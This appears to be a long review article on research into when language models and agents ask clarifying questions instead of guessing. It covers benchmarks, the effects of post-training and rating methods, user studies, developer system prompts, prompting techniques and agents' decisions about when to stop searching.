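On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal was almost as good after 10% of the task as at the start, but by 30% it had lost three-quarters of its value. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, but the models defaulted to JSON. An early message corrected them at once. When the message came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard several steps, and when it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

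On the coding tasks, an answer about the goal still gave roughly two-thirds of its full benefit when it came 90% of the way through the task. If the formula is right, no more than a third of the work was beyond repair by then, perhaps because code is easy to rewrite. The samples are small, with 18 to 31 combinations of model and task in each row, which probably explains why some late answers appear to help more than knowing the fact from the start.

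Gulati and colleagues go further in their summary, claiming that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Their results don't support this as a general rule. On MCP-Atlas, late information about inputs coincided with a lower score, 25% instead of 33%, but every late answer in the coding rows helped. On a third benchmark, a simulated office, success was so rare even with all the facts that timing made no clear difference.

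The researchers then let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on the office tasks. The instructions said that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

GPT-5.2 asked in half the sessions, which isn't obviously too much given that every task was missing information, though Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier". The rates depend on the setup. Pu and colleagues found the three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts across LHAW's full set of office tasks, which includes the ones Gulati and colleagues used.

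### One agent to find gaps and another to write code

A model writing code may not check whether it has enough information, so some researchers give that job to a second agent. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster tested this on vague versions of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks, with one agent looking for missing information and the other writing the code. The pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. The pair asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

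*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about this work, gives 54.8% for an agent that couldn't ask and 70.4% for one with the full instructions. By these figures, the single agent closed about two-fifths of the gap, and the pair closed nearly all of it.

The advantage was much smaller when *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a different benchmark, ClarifyCodeBench, which lists the questions each programming task requires. *CONTRA* scored models with a measure similar to Ask-F1. Averaged over GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second agent raised the score from 25.3% to 27.3%. It helped the models find more of the required questions, but a smaller share of the questions they asked were on the list. This test scored the questions and not the finished code, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but a second agent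 evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself.

Fang and colleagues got a better score, 41.2%, by checking whether each question would make a difference. Their system works as follows:

1. It lists possible questions and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the instructions already answer.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other.
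4. It runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups give different results. At least two programs in a group must agree for a result to count.
5. It asks the questions one at a time and drops any that the user's earlier replies have settled.

This applies the value of information in practice, but each question takes a lot of computation. It also suits short programs better than tasks such as sending emails, which an agent can't try both ways.

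### How agents ask the user

An agent can ask questions in ordinary text, but many developers give it a dedicated tool for this. The one in Gulati and colleagues' experiment has a description of when to use it and fields for a question and optional context. When the agent calls the tool, the software pauses the work, passes the question to the user and adds the reply to the text that the model continues. The call also lets the software distinguish a question from a finished answer.

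Commercial coding agents already have features for asking users questions. Trinh and colleagues list a tool called AskUserQuestion in Claude Code and interactive modes in Codex and Cursor. But in tests for Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics*, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity, the three products with their own question tools, seldom used them.

Part of the reason is the software and instructions around the model. Scale AI found that these sometimes strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to implementation. An agent in such a system may be unable to ask about gaps in its instructions that appear only after work has started.

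## Why do chat models tend to answer first?

Some agents rarely ask clarifying questions because the software around them discourages it. An ordinary chat window doesn't, yet chat models still answer most incomplete requests without asking. If next-token prediction causes this habit, a base model should have it too. If post-training causes it, a base model should ask about as often as people do, and the rate should fall during post-training.

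### People and models in the same conversations

For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. In each conversation, one person acts as the expert, such as the teacher. For each of the expert's messages, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next message instead, so the model and the expert always responded to the same history.

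The researchers counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and acknowledgements such as "I see". These three "grounding acts" help speakers make sure they understand each other. On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one. The table shows the share of messages with a clarifying question.

| Conversations | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05% | 0.00% |
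| English lessons | 3.77% | 0.57% |
| Persuasion | 0.28% | 0.00% |

In one support conversation, someone wrote that they had been cheated on and had ended the relationship. The human supporter restated this and asked, "is this right?" GPT-3.5's reply expressed sympathy for such a difficult experience but included no such check.

People rarely asked clarifying questions either, so the gap between people and models is large in relative terms but at most about three messages in a hundred. Shaikh and colleagues also saw a larger gap in newer OpenAI models, but this came from follow-up questions. In the support conversations, GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older-style model, asked follow-up questions in 29% of its messages, about as often as people, while GPT-4 did so in 12%. GPT-4 asked clarifying questions slightly more often, in 0.35% of its messages compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5 Instruct.

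### Did post-training remove the questions?

Researchers can't use OpenAI's models to tell which stage of training matters, because the company doesn't release the versions from between stages. Shaikh and colleagues therefore trained a small open model, Mistral 7B. They first trained it to imitate example conversations from a dataset called UltraChat. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset in which a language model made the comparisons.

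They saved ten versions of the model during each stage, ran every version on the support conversations, and measured how well the model and the human supporters agreed on which messages should contain a clarifying question. More imitation training didn't change this agreement, but more preference optimization reduced it. The correlation between the amount of preference optimization and the agreement was −0.78. Agreement on follow-up questions and acknowledgements also fell.

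The model still asked clarifying questions after preference optimization, at a rate of 0.93%, compared with 0.47% after imitation training. Each conversation had 22 messages, half of them from the supporter, so these rates amount to no more than about 10 and 5 messages out of 1,100. The agreement was already poor before preference optimization, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.10 afterward, and both figures have wide margins of error.

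Shaikh and colleagues' second comparison includes a base model and uses versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on real human feedback. PPO, in the last row, is a reinforcement learning method that uses a scoring model.

| Version of Llama 7B | Messages with a clarifying question | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.01% | 0.14 |
| After imitation training | 2.24% | 0.14 |
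| After imitation training and DPO | 2.11% | 0.05 |
| After imitation training and PPO | 2.58% | 0.07 |

The base model asked clarifying questions almost exactly as often as the human supporters, whose rate was 3.05%. This is expected from a system that matches the frequencies in its training text, and it counts against the idea that prediction alone makes models ask too rarely. But the base model mostly asked in different places from people. For comparison, two counsellors who wrote the next message independently had an agreement of 0.48, though this is based on only four clarifying questions.

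Llama's rate of asking fell mostly with imitation training, and the version trained with PPO asked slightly more often than the one before it. These changes are again small, at most eight or nine messages. Preference optimization consistently reduced the models' agreement with people, which is fairly good evidence that it made these models worse at judging when to ask. The evidence that it made them ask less is weak.

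The models were also small and are now old, and the training tests covered only emotional support. No one seems to have published a repeat of the Mistral experiment on a newer model. The closest later evidence is AbstentionBench's test of Llama 3.1 8B, which abstained much less often after imitation training when the context lacked a necessary detail. That fits the Llama 7B results better than the Mistral ones, although the test measured whether the model abstained at all, not just whether it asked a question.

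### A small preference against questions

Shaikh and colleagues also searched the training data in UltraFeedback and found questions in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. A reply with a question was therefore the preferred one about 43% of the time. The count includes follow-up questions, such as offers of more help, so it doesn't show how the labelling model rated clarifying questions in particular.

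Even a mild preference can have a large effect on a model. Developers usually assume that the chance of reply A beating reply B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

By this formula, a reply that wins 43% of the time has a reward about 0.29 lower than its rival's. Preference optimization then divides the reward by β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. β is often set to 0.1, so the difference is nearly 3β. In the toy corpus of Rosberg replies, a difference of 3β lowered the chance of a question from 10% to about 0.6%.

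The calculation describes the best possible result of the training, which real models don't reach. It would be a poor forecast for Mistral, whose clarifying questions did not become less frequent. But it shows that training can suppress questions even if raters dislike them only slightly.

### Judging one reply at a time

Raters could prefer answers even if they don't dislike questions, because they usually read a conversation and compare candidates for the next reply without seeing what would follow. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, describes a dataset of such comparisons by more than 6,400 people, who judged only the assistant's last turn even in longer conversations.

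Suppose a user asks about Rosberg's first Grand Prix, and there is an 80% chance they mean Nico. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and having to reply to a clarifying question subtracts 0.1. The table compares a rater who judges only the next reply with one who sees how the conversation ends.

| Next reply | Value of this reply alone | Value of the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
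| Gives Nico's debut | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks "Keke or Nico?" | 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

The first rater prefers the guess by 0.6, and the second prefers the question by 0.3. Training on the first rater's choices teaches the model to guess, although both raters want the user to get the right date. The first rater would prefer the question only if the guess did more harm than good on average, which happens when p is below L / (1 + L). With L = 1, the guess would need to have less than an even chance of being right. A rater who has never heard of Keke would value the guess at 1, which makes the bias toward guessing stronger.

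Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why models presume one meaning. They also trained three small models that always asked a clarifying question, and used a scoring model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons to choose the better questions. The final answers of two models improved by 2.4 and 0.7 points out of 100, and those of the third got 0.6 points worse. Labels based on the simulated outcome improved all three by at least 5 points. Judging the next reply alone is evidently a poor way to tell good questions from bad ones. But these models asked every time, so the comparison doesn't show whether single-turn judgement makes models ask less.

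Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, offer the same explanation. A "conversational prior" is a model's tendency to respond in a particular way, for example by answering directly, covering several cases or asking. The researchers write U for how useful a response is to a user with goal θ who has sent request q. Single-turn training looks for the model that maximises the average of

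U(θ, q, a)

where a is the next reply. For the whole conversation, the model should instead maximise the average of

U(θ, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …)

where o₁ is what the user says after the first reply, and so on. The first formula has no place for anything the user says later, so it can't give a question credit for drawing out a useful fact.

In a test of GPT-4 on film recommendations, a simulated user had up to four preferences, such as genre, and the vaguest requests mentioned at most one. The score was the share of these preferences that the recommended films met. When GPT-4 asked a question first, it scored zero on that turn because it hadn't recommended anything. After the user replied, its recommendations were better than when it answered at once, especially for the vaguest requests. But by default, GPT-4 mostly answered directly, however vague the request was.

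This shows that questions could have helped and that GPT-4 seldom asked them, but it doesn't show that single-turn ratings were the cause. The simulated users also answered every question truthfully, and real users may not.

A second problem, according to Herlihy and colleagues, is that raters aren't the users. A rater has to guess what the user wanted, and may like long answers more than someone who has to read them for a purpose. Both factors would lead raters to favour a reply that looks complete.

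### What happens when raters disagree

When a request is ambiguous, raters may disagree about which reply is better, and developers might take that disagreement as a sign that the model should have asked a clarifying question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that underspecified requests contributed to 20% of the disagreements they examined in one set of human comparisons and 22% in another. For example, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The two replies followed different reasonable readings of the request. One described itself as a reliable server, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input.

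Developers often reduce such a split to a single label by majority vote. If each of five raters has an 80% chance of reading "Rosberg" as Nico, a majority will do so 94% of the time. The label then favors the reply about Nico and omits that one reader in five would take the name to mean somebody else. Some datasets, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference*, instead leave out the comparisons that divide raters most. That avoids a misleading label but probably also removes some of the requests from which a model could learn to ask.

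Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained some scoring models on majority labels and others on every rater's individual vote. Either way, the models favoured one reply about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

### Scores that reward a guess

Many developers now also use language models as judges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had one score replies to underspecified requests. Replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. They also examined WildBench, a benchmark that uses a model to judge replies to real users' requests. Among the requests most likely to divide raters, they found six underspecified ones where a model had asked for clarification, and the reply that asked lost in five. Six cases are very few, but the judge has the same difficulty as a human rater, because it has to score a question without the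 exchange that would have followed.

Tests with a fixed answer key are even harsher on clarifying questions, because they score them like the "I don't know" that Kalai and colleagues discussed. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "Keke or Nico?" scores 0 because nobody is there to reply. Taking points off for wrong answers would help, but a question would still score no more than "I don't know", with no credit for the better answer the model could give after the user's reply.

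Scoring rules can also make a model decline too often. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined far too many of them. The strongest penalty tested corrected much of this problem, and the model remained good at spotting unanswerable questions. A model's willingness to answer therefore depends heavily on how developers score its mistakes.

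*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) describes a benchmark designed with this in mind. Its score subtracts points for wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. The penalty for irrelevant questions starts low and grows as the user reveals more, because a constant penalty would have pushed models towards making assumptions.

### Do people mind being asked?

If people dislike questions, raters who prefer answers may be right. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) measured how many questions people would put up with. Participants read about a product from Amazon, then answered yes-or-no questions from a program that was trying to find it. They could stop at any time.

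People answered an average of 11.4 questions per product when the program corrected their mistakes, and 21 when it took their answers as given. Each answer took about seven seconds. With corrections, 77% of people said they stopped because the program had found the product, and 14% because they were tired of answering. Without corrections, the program found products more slowly, and 34% said they stopped because they were tired. People seem to tolerate many quick questions as long as they can see progress. But the participants were paid, and the program showed them updated results after each answer.

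The participants' answers were wrong 12–17% of the time, which reduces the value of asking. Suppose 80% of users mean Nico and 15% of replies to "Keke or Nico?" are wrong. A model that asks and follows the reply will be right 85% of the time, compared with 80% for one that always guesses Nico. Few people would make this mistake, since they know which driver they mean. The participants, however, had to remember details of a product they had just read about. Their error rate is more relevant to questions like "How big is your living room?"

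Whether people engage with a clarifying question also depends on what it asks. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports that a web search engine often showed general questions such as "what would you like to know about" the topic, but people engaged with them relatively little. According to *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), people engaged more with specific questions. They also engaged when one meaning had seemed so obvious that they noticed the ambiguity only after searching. A search engine can show a question above the results, where users can ignore it, but a chat model that only asks a question makes them wait for an answer.

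Sometimes users' answers to clarifying questions don't improve the result. In *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, Tix and Binsted had GPT-3.5 ask people three questions before writing a letter or other short document. It also wrote a version from the original request alone. About half the participants preferred the version without the questions, although none of them found the questions annoying. Some liked the unexpected ideas GPT-3.5 added when it had less information. The pilot had only eight participants, who completed the task 14 times in total.

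*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent experiment, found clear benefits and a drawback that earlier studies hadn't measured. It gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with fixed requirements, such as installation within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, for example whether they would install the lock themselves. Everyone then saw three recommendations in total, two of which broke a requirement, for instance by including a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

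| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Requested a change to suit their preferences | 19% | 11% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only 17% of those who answered questions agreed that it took extra effort. But they then checked recommendations less carefully and accepted more of the faulty ones. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in a part of the decision that the questions had covered, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere.

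Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who have answered a question feel the matter is settled. The recommendations may also have suited them better, since the model had to choose preferences at random for people it hadn't asked. Acceptance rose by about as much for correct recommendations as for faulty ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept any recommendation, but no worse at telling good ones from bad. This is harmless if the model rarely makes mistakes after asking, but it removes some of the benefit of asking if mistakes are common.

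The researchers had also chosen the most useful questions in advance and offered two clear options for each. People would probably be less patient with a model that asked weaker questions or asked before every answer.

### Answering and stating the assumption

A model can state its assumption and answer, rather than ask or silently guess. For example, it can write, "Assuming you mean Nico, it was Bahrain in 2006." Most users then get their answer at once, and those who meant someone else can see the wrong assumption and correct it.

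Whether it beats asking depends on how many users read the warning. Take the user who is having a trophy engraved, for whom a wrong answer scores −4. Suppose again that there is an 80% chance of Nico, and that replying to a question costs 0.4. A silent guess is worth 0 on average and a question is worth 0.6. If a user who meant Keke notices the assumption with probability s, and loses 0.5 by having to correct it, a stated assumption is worth

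1 − 0.2 × [0.5s + 5(1 − s)]

That comes to 0.9 if everyone notices and 0 if nobody does. It equals the value of asking when s is two-thirds, so the model should state its assumption only if at least two-thirds of the users it misread would notice the error. If an agent is about to delete files, the user may see the assumption too late to prevent the deletion.

Covering both readings avoids the problem but makes the reply longer. Herlihy and colleagues used word count as a rough measure of the user's effort and found that clarifying questions took the least. With the vaguest requests, direct answers were the longest replies, because GPT-4 added explanations and long lists of films.

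Models can overuse these alternatives. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes a model whose prompt let it answer directly, ask a question or give several answers. On the AmbigQA questions, it asked and gave several answers too often. On another dataset, where each question came with a table and the earlier conversation, it mostly answered directly. Tests by Sadi and colleagues showed that, without such a prompt, models seldom mention their assumptions.

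A model can also leave a blank for a missing detail instead of asking for it. In Tix and Binsted's pilot, GPT-3.5 did this with placeholders such as "[your name]" in the documents it wrote. Participants saw no benefit in supplying such details beforehand when they could fill them in later.

Answering first can also protect users' privacy. Shaikh and colleagues warn that a model that asks many questions may lead people to reveal sensitive information, particularly when they are seeking emotional support. If a reply covers several cases, the user can disclose less. For example, someone who wants to know the rules on sick pay could read what applies to each type of illness without telling the model which one they have. A developer who wants models to ask more should therefore include in c both what the user has to disclose and the time it takes them to reply.

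### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior", allows models both to ask questions and to state assumptions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists one rule as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". This rule is a guideline, the kind that gives way most easily to what users and developers want. The October 2025 version treats misunderstanding a task as a serious risk for models that act on their own, in the same category as obeying malicious instructions hidden in a website.

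Anthropic's instructions favour answering more strongly. The system prompts for Claude Opus 5 and the earlier Opus 4.7 both favour making an attempt over asking a question, so the habit is partly deliberate, at least in Anthropic's own apps. These prompts don't apply when developers or researchers use the models directly, so they can't explain low rates of asking in tests run that way. Neither company specifies how likely or how harmful a mistake must be before its model should ask.

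The companies' instructions to their raters might show whether training follows the same policy. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that outsiders can't check whether a model behaves as those instructions intended, because companies keep this part of their work private. A model that guesses about Rosberg may be doing what its developers asked raters to reward, or it may have learned to guess because the raters never saw what would have happened if it had asked a question.

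## Can a prompt make a model ask when it should?

A developer who wants a model to ask more clarifying questions can write an instruction, which is quicker than retraining and leaves the network unchanged. Instructions are also a good test of the argument about prediction, because if a next-token predictor couldn't treat a task as unfinished, no instruction could make it ask a sensible clarifying question.

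### An early demonstration

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, took 200 trivia questions and made an ambiguous copy of each by removing a detail. "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" They put both versions to text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model with imitation training, using this procedure:

1. A program shows the model a few example questions, each labelled as ambiguous or not with the word "True" or "False", followed by the new question. It then reads off the probability that the next token is "True".
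2. If the probability is low, the model answers the question.
3. If it is high, the program adds a line announcing a clarifying question, and the model continues the text by writing one.
4. A language model that has the original question plays the user and replies.
5. The model answers, with the whole exchange in its prompt.

A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, but a right answer after an unnecessary question scored 0.8. The table gives the average score out of 100, and what it would have been without the penalty.

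| Method | Score | Score without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 34.25 | 34.25 |
| Instruction to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Always asks | 48.25 | 53.5 |
| CLAM | 54.4 | 54.75 |

The plain instruction helped little because the model still rarely asked. Always asking produced nearly as many right answers as CLAM, but the penalty for unnecessary questions lowered its score by 5.25 points and CLAM's by only 0.35. This implies that CLAM asked for clarification on roughly one in fifteen of the clear questions.

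Kuhn and colleagues repeated the tests with davinci, a base model. It was less reliable at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but the researchers judged its clarifying questions suitable for 97% of the ambiguous trivia questions, compared with 84% for text-davinci-002.

These questions were easy to recognise as incomplete because they used "she" without first mentioning anyone. Another dataset was closer to the Rosberg question, with names that two different things share. Both models wrote a suitable clarifying question 99% of the time, but the prompt had already described the two candidates.

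### What the prompt changed

Davinci was trained only to predict text, but when prompted it could still signal that a question was incomplete and write the question that would complete it. This refutes the strongest version of the argument, that a next-token predictor cannot ask when it should. The argument's premises about the training objective still hold, because the prompt changed only the text the model was continuing, not the loss or anything the model had learned.

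A predictor's chance of asking is an average over the kinds of conversation, k, that the text so far might belong to:

P(ask | text) = Σ_k P(k | text) × P(ask | k, text)

In the earlier example, the best predictor asked 13.5% of the time because professionals, who asked 80% of the time, wrote only 5% of the text. A prompt that reads like the start of a professional's transcript might raise professionals' share of the matching text to 90%, which would raise the chance of a question to 73%. Consistent with this, Kuhn and colleagues suspected that models seldom ask by default because their training text contains few conversations with clarifying questions.

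The formula also shows how a prompt can fail. It may make the model continue the text as a conversation in which people ask many questions, without making those questions depend on what the request leaves out.

CLAM avoided this problem by having ordinary code decide whether to ask. The code followed a rule written by the researchers, which compared the model's probability of "True" with a threshold. The model supplied only that probability and the wording of the question.

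### Letting the model interview the user

A year later, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested prompted questions on people. They told GPT-4 to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, in order to learn one of three things about a person:

- which online articles they would want to read
- when, if ever, they thought it was right to steal a loaf of bread
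- which email addresses they thought a website should accept

The study had 388 participants. Some answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes, while others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, such as particular articles, and GPT-4 used the conversation or the paragraph to predict their judgements.

In six of ten comparisons, the predictions were better after people answered GPT-4's questions than after they wrote a paragraph. On a measure that also rewarded learning quickly, the questions did better in seven of ten. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in all three domains, though the difference in the loaf-of-bread domain could have been chance. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less demanding.

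Questions can help because people don't think of every case in advance. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A model following the written rule would have wrongly rejected that address.

The experiment provides little evidence about when to ask, because the prompt told GPT-4 to ask every time and a timer ended the questioning. Li and colleagues suggested that an explicit measure of uncertainty might improve the choice of questions. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) describes a test of this idea, using a separate program to track what was still uncertain about a person's preferences. When each question was a choice between two options, the program picked better questions than the prompted model did alone.

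Prompted models now word clarifying questions well. In *AGENT-CQ*, Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared model-written and human-written questions for ambiguous web searches. The models' questions improved the search results more, but someone had already decided that these searches needed a question.

### Asking more often or at the right time

An instruction can easily make a model ask more questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clear up ambiguities, ask follow-up questions and acknowledge what people said in the emotional support conversations, but not to overdo it. The table shows how often each kind of question appeared and how well its position agreed with where human supporters asked. As before, an agreement of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agreement figures for people compare two counsellors.

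| Measure | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 42.3% |
| Agreement on follow-up questions | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Messages with a clarifying question | 3.1% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Agreement on clarifying questions | 0.48 | 0 | −0.02 |

The model went from asking too few follow-up questions to asking 50% more than people did, despite the warning not to overdo it. The timing of the follow-up questions improved somewhat. Clarifying questions remained rare, and their timing didn't improve.

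The sample is too small to support Shaikh and colleagues' description of the agreement between the model and people on clarifying questions as significantly worse than chance. The model asked about 13 clarifying questions in 1,100 messages, and people asked about 34. If none of these coincided, the score would be the −0.02 reported, but random placement would produce only 0.4 matches on average. It is safer to conclude only that there was no sign the instruction taught GPT-3.5 where to clarify. Shaikh and colleagues tested just one instruction, on a model that is now old.

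Tests on newer models show a similar pattern. *Ambig-DS* compares two policies for data-science agents, one that encourages questions and one that discourages them. When encouraged, agents asked many questions about ambiguous tasks, but also about complete ones. The unnecessary questions mostly concerned style, information the agents already had, or guidance outside the task. Discouraging questions removed many of these but also useful ones, and the agents then often chose an interpretation without mentioning it.

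In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. Llama 4 Scout, also given only a prompt, gained little from its extra questions on RegretBench.

Prompts don't always fail in this way. In the coding tests described earlier, a strong instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 ask about most vague tasks and few complete ones, but it made Llama 3.1 70B ask about nearly everything. An instruction to ask when necessary works only if the model can tell when a question is needed.

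More detailed instructions may improve that judgement. In *Who won the last elections?*, Huang (2025) gave models a list of the ways a question can be underspecified, and they became significantly better at detecting such questions. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B answered "When did we become a unified country?" for the United States without knowing where the user was from. But Huang did not test whether models ask for clarification when they detect an underspecified question.

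### The same prompt on different models

A prompt that suits one model may not suit another. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) gave seven models the same instructions, which were to write "CLEAR" if the user's last message in a conversation had one clear interpretation, and to write a clarifying question otherwise.

The 383 test conversations were of three kinds. In the ambiguous ones, a user might ask about the rewards of "this credit card" after the assistant had recommended two cards. In the hard but clear ones, the wording looked ambiguous but the conversation made the meaning clear. For example, a user who has said they work in the Northeast division asks when "this division" offers its services. The rest were plainly clear. The table shows how often six of the models asked a clarifying question, and how often a small model that He and colleagues had trained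 for the task did.

| Model | Ambiguous | Hard but clear | Plainly clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 42% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 81% | 34% | 17% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 79% | 37% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 8% | 10% |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 27% | 44% | 12% |
| Granite 4.1 3B after training | 91% | 4% | 1% |

Given the same instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol asked clarifying questions about nearly every ambiguous message and about half of the hard but clear ones. GPT-4o asked about only half of the ambiguous messages and seldom asked unnecessarily. A developer who had tuned a prompt to make GPT-4o ask more would probably have to rewrite it for GPT-5.6 Sol.

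GPT-4o had the highest overall accuracy of the prompted models, 79.4% compared with 73.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only because most test conversations were clear. If half had been ambiguous, GPT-5.6 Sol would have led by about 79% to 70%. Which model asks better in practice therefore depends partly on how many real requests are incomplete.

The hard but clear messages make prompted models look somewhat worse than they are. To collect these messages, He and colleagues had a language model write messages meant to be ambiguous, then kept the ones that people judged clear. This favoured messages that mislead language models. Two of the researchers also disagreed about 4 of the 20 hard but clear messages they both labelled. Neither problem explains why GPT-5.6 Sol asked about more than a quarter of the plainly clear messages.

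Before training, the 3-billion-parameter Granite model asked about hard but clear messages more often than about ambiguous ones. After training on about 3,500 examples, it was right 96.6% of the time. Removing the hard but clear examples from a similar model's training data raised its rate of asking about such messages from 13% to 65%.

The trained model had an advantage because its examples came from the same process as the test and showed when the researchers thought a model should ask. The other models had only a description of the rules. A prompt with several worked examples, like the one in CLAM, might have narrowed the gap. Still, the similar model scored over 90% on conversations about banking and telecommunications, which its training data didn't cover.

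### Stopping when the source is no help

Knowing when to stop asking is a separate problem. The sharpest test of it comes from *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), in which agents questioned a search tool rather than a user. A tool doesn't get annoyed or fail the way people do, but the researchers could control exactly when it was helpful, which nobody can do with people.

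Each question required two facts, which were in two of the ten paragraphs the agent could search. The agent had eight actions, including submitting an answer. To make the search tool fail, the researchers replaced its result with an unrelated paragraph. Depending on the run, the tool always failed, never failed, recovered after one, two or three failures, or failed from the third result on. An agent would do badly if it always gave up at the first failure, because the tool might recover, or if it never gave up, because it might run out of actions.

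After each result, the researchers asked the model in a copy of the conversation whether the result had been useful, then discarded the copy so that the agent's own conversation was unaffected. When the tool was failing, every model whose judgements they recorded called the results useless 97–100% of the time. When they first saw a paragraph containing a needed fact, most of the models called it useful 77–98% of the time, although Qwen2.5 7B did so only 57% of the time.

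Yet the agents rarely acted on these judgements. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3 8B answered 1 of 292 questions, and Qwen3 32B answered 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 1 of 284, but when the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

The agents' stated beliefs don't explain this either. At 595 points, Llama 3.1 8B reported that answering immediately was more likely to succeed than continuing, but it answered at only 32 of them.

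### Evidence or the clock?

If an agent answers more often after five useless results than after two, it may be responding to the evidence. It may also just be responding to the passage of time, because when a tool keeps failing, the number of useless results grows with every step. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared conversations of the same length:

Δ = P(answers, when it judged every result so far useless) − P(answers, when it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful)

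They calculated this difference after three, four, five and six results and combined the figures. An agent that always answers after its fifth result does so whether or not an earlier result was useful, so its Δ is 0. An agent that answers after five useless results in a row has a positive Δ, but it is below 1 because after three or four results the agent continues in either case. A simulated agent with this rule scored 0.38.

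A negative Δ means the agent answers more often when it has already found something useful. That can be sensible, so the researchers estimated the effect of useless results separately. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each additional useless result lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised the chance.

### What instructions changed

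The original prompt didn't mention the eight-action limit or that a missing answer would count as wrong, so continuing to search may have seemed reasonable. Zhang and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt, and the table gives Δ for each. For the last row, they kept the original prompt and had the software enforce the rule.

| Addition | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
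|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission, the action limit and a countdown | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission and a rule: answer after five useless results in a row | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Permission, the limit and a price per search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
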